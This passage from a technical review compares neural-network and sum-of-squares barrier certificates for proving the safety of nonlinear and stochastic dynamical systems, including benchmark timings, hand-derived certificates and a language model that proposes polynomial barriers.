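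The algorithm finds one boundary piece between a safe and an unsafe state, then moves to neighbouring pieces along h = 0. This assumes the boundary is connected. If a certified set surrounds an obstacle and also has an outer edge, its boundary has two disconnected parts, and the search would find only one.

For nonlinear systems, dReal does the final check on each piece. With two hidden layers of 96 neurons, the whole procedure took 774 seconds for a two-state system and 19,686 seconds for a three-state one. With two layers of eight neurons, it took eight seconds for a linear four-state system and 348 seconds for a nonlinear six-state one. With two layers of 12 neurons, it took 31,113 seconds (more than eight hours) on the six-state system and found the certificate invalid.

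Other exact methods also verify large networks on small systems. *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (2023) verified a network with two layers of 48 neurons on the two-state Darboux system in 14 seconds, while dReal and Z3 each needed more than three hours. The number of pieces grew with both the size of the network and the number of states. *SEEV* (2024) cut the time to verify a 512-neuron network on the same system from 631 seconds to 3.3, mostly by using a simpler sufficient condition that is enough to verify most pieces.

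### Training until the loss is a proof

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) merges the two stages. During training, the method passes whole sets of states through the network instead of single samples, using zonotopes, which are boxes generalised to allow slanted sides. The loss measures how far the worst value in each enclosure violates a barrier condition, so a loss of zero proves all the conditions. To find the states where h = 0, the method repeatedly splits the state space and discards the parts that cannot contain any.

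The method solved 13 benchmarks with up to nine states, each from ten random starting networks, and the average time never exceeded 19 seconds. This is weaker evidence that neural certificates scale with dimension than it appears, because the network had a single linear layer on every system with four or more states. Such an h is affine, so its boundary is flat and its gradient is constant, which removes the hard part of the verification.

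These systems are in fact easy enough to solve by hand. The nine-state benchmark includes several sine terms, and each state ranges from −0.3 to 0.3. Take

h = 0.32x₁ + x₂ + 0.297

which is at least 0.001 at the starting states and at most −0.001 at the unsafe ones. Throughout the box, ẋ₁ ≥ 0.976 and ẋ₂ = x₃ ≥ −0.3, so ḣ is at least 0.012. The sines never enter, because they affect only states that h leaves out. The same h works for the versions with three, five and seven states.

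The eight-state benchmark is a linear chain in which each state is the derivative of the one before. (The printed formula has one entry too many, so this follows the usual form.) The function

h = 576x₁ + 1824x₂ + 2356x₃ + 1624x₄ + 649x₅ + 151x₆ + 19x₇ + x₈

satisfies ḣ = −h everywhere, so it can never change sign. It is positive at the starting states, where every coordinate is near 1, and negative at the unsafe ones, where every coordinate is near −2. This proof covers all time. The trained certificate covers only the box from −2.2 to 2.2. At the start, x₈ falls at a rate of about 14,400 per second, so every trajectory leaves that box within 0.3 milliseconds.

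Kranzlmüller and colleagues also tried networks with hidden layers on the four-state version of the chain. The single linear layer succeeded in every run, in about a second. With one hidden layer of eight neurons, between 40% and 90% of runs succeeded, depending on how finely the method divided the state space, and the average time was between 47 and 362 seconds. With two hidden layers, at most half of the runs succeeded. Some of the nonlinear benchmarks require the simple two- and three-layer networks, but those benchmarks have only two or three states.

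### SOS and neural tools on the same systems

The paper also compares against PRoTECT, which finds polynomial barriers by sum-of-squares programming, and FOSSIL, which trains a network, has an SMT solver search for violations and retrains with the counterexamples. PRoTECT solved six of the 13 systems. The table lists average times in seconds for those six.

| System | States | Set-based training | FOSSIL | PRoTECT |
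|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Sets | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Polynomial | 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Lyapunov | 3 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 16.9 |
| Linear chain | 4 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 0.8 |
| Linear chain | 6 | 3.1 | 12.2 | 7.7 |
| Linear chain | 8 | 1.0 | 47.7 | 67.8 |

FOSSIL failed in three of ten runs on the six-state chain and two of ten on the eight-state one, while PRoTECT never failed on these systems. Kranzlmüller and colleagues do not give the degree of PRoTECT's polynomials. If the degree were one, the eight-state chain would be a tiny problem for an SOS program too.

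PRoTECT's failures are due more to its input format than to SOS. It accepts only polynomial dynamics, although SOS can handle sines through lifting or a polynomial with an error band. It also requires box-shaped sets. In the Darboux benchmark, the unsafe set is the parabola-shaped region x₁ + x₂² ≤ 0, and the smallest box around it overlaps the starting set, so no certificate can exist for the boxed problem.

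An SOS program can use the parabola directly. The dynamics are ẋ₁ = x₂ + 2x₁x₂ and ẋ₂ = −x₁ + 2x₁² − x₂². Vertovec and colleagues cite a report that semidefinite methods find no barrier of degree below six for this system, which has made it a standard demonstration of what neural barriers can express. Yet the quadratic

h = 12x₂² − 8x₁² + 10x₁ − 5

is a barrier certificate. Multiplying out gives ḣ + 2x₂h = 0, so h cannot change sign along a trajectory. On the unsafe set, −h is at least 8x₁² + 2x₁ + 5, which is always positive. On the starting set, where x₁ is between 0 and 1 and x₂ between 1 and 2, h is at least 7. A search that fixes λ₁ as a constant excludes this proof, because it needs λ₁ = 2x₂. So does a program that demands a strict margin, because ḣ is exactly zero on the boundary. The neural certificates may still cover a larger set.

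SOS did better on the turning vehicle and the planar multirotor. Chaubey and colleagues report that FOSSIL 2.0, the 2024 version of the tool, did not finish within 10,000 seconds on either model. Their lifted SOS search was close to its best coverage after about 350 seconds on the vehicle and 6,900 seconds on the multirotor. This result covers only one neural tool, and the faster verifiers from 2025 and 2026 might do better. However, the two models have five and six states, more than any system on which Vertovec and colleagues' verifier has a published result.

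### A language model that guesses the polynomial

In *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, Ren and Zhao (2026) use a neural network to propose a polynomial barrier rather than as the barrier itself. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on 100,000 systems paired with certificates. Given a new system as text, the model writes a polynomial h, and three convex SOS programs check it. The table shows the share of 1,000 test systems that each method solved.

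| States | Language model with SOS check | PENBMI | FOSSIL 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6% | 54.8% | 95.2% |
| 3 | 61.6% | 38.8% | 73.9% |
| 4 | 50.8% | 24.8% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 27.2% | 24.3% |

The language model took 1.8 seconds per system on average, compared with 24.5 for the bilinear solver PENBMI. Excluding training time, that is a factor of 13, not the "several orders of magnitude" claimed in the abstract.

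The test systems also favour the language model, because Ren and Zhao generated them in the same way as the training data. They chose h, then built dynamics for which ḣ = ‖∇h‖². This is a sum of squares, so the condition on ḣ holds with λ₁ = 0. A convex SOS search with λ₁ fixed at zero would have been the natural baseline, but the comparison includes only the harder bilinear search. Every test system has a certificate by construction, so when any of the three methods failed, it was because it could not find or prove one.

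### The best case for each side

Networks have their clearest advantage when the dynamics are not polynomial or the safe region has an awkward shape. The cart-pole's equations contain sines, cosines and a quotient. Linear bound propagation needs only bounds on their derivatives, while an SOS program has to add variables for the angle and multiply out the denominator, which raises the degree. Another of Vertovec and colleagues' benchmarks has a disc and an L-shaped obstacle in the same plane. A single network gave a certified set that avoids both, but a single low-degree polynomial cannot closely follow the corners of the L.

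SOS has the advantage of covering the whole region with one convex program, without dividing it. Dai and colleagues certified a quadrotor with 13 states using quadratic functions with at most 105 coefficients each. Halving that state space once in every direction would give a neural verifier 8,192 pieces to check. The SOS certificate is also short enough to publish and recheck with an eigenvalue test. A network with four inputs and two layers of 64 neurons has 4,545 weights, and rechecking the cart-pole proof means recomputing the bounds on millions of simplices.

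As Kranzlmüller and colleagues point out, certificates from numerical optimisation are unsound until someone verifies them. But rounding affects neural verifiers too. A neural verifier's bounds are rigorous only if the code rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up.

### Random disturbances and another polynomial test

If random disturbances act on the system, a certificate usually gives a probability of staying safe for K steps. Amorese and Lahijanian (2025), in *On Polynomial Stochastic Barrier Functions*, compare two ways to find one for a discrete-time system. With the safe side positive, the function must satisfy these conditions:

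- h ≤ 1 throughout the region;
- h ≤ 0 at the unsafe states;
- h ≥ 1 − η at the starting states;
- from any safe state, the expected value of h falls by at most γ in one step.

The system then stays safe for K steps with probability at least 1 − η − Kγ. With η = 0.01 and γ = 0.001, for example, the bound for 50 steps is 94%.

The usual method proves these inequalities with SOS multipliers. The alternative is to write each polynomial in the Bernstein basis, whose members are nonnegative on the unit box and sum to 1. A polynomial is therefore never less than its smallest Bernstein coefficient on the box. These coefficients depend linearly on the ordinary ones, so the search becomes a linear program.

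A Bernstein test may need a higher degree than an SOS test to prove that a polynomial is nonnegative. For example, x² − x + 0.3 equals (x − ½)² + 0.05, so the SOS test succeeds. On [0, 1], its Bernstein coefficients of degree two are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.3, and the negative coefficient makes the test inconclusive. At degree five the coefficients are 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and the proof succeeds. With degree five in each variable, however, a polynomial has 1,296 coefficients for four variables and more than two billion for 12. Splitting the interval at ½ also works, but in higher dimensions the number of pieces grows, as it does for neural verifiers.

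In theory, the Bernstein bounds converge to the true minimum as the degree rises, but Amorese and Lahijanian had difficulty matching SOS with them in experiments. As with DSOS, the optimisation problem was easier but the results were weaker.

*Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues, 2022) combines neural network bounds with SOS for systems whose dynamics are a trained network plus Gaussian noise. The method divides the safe set into pieces and encloses the network between two linear functions on each piece. An SOS program then searches for one polynomial barrier that works for every next state the bounds allow. The paper reports that the method handles networks with several layers and hundreds of neurons per layer, because the SOS program contains only the linear bounds. However, each piece adds an SOS condition,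 so finely dividing a high-dimensional region makes the program large again.
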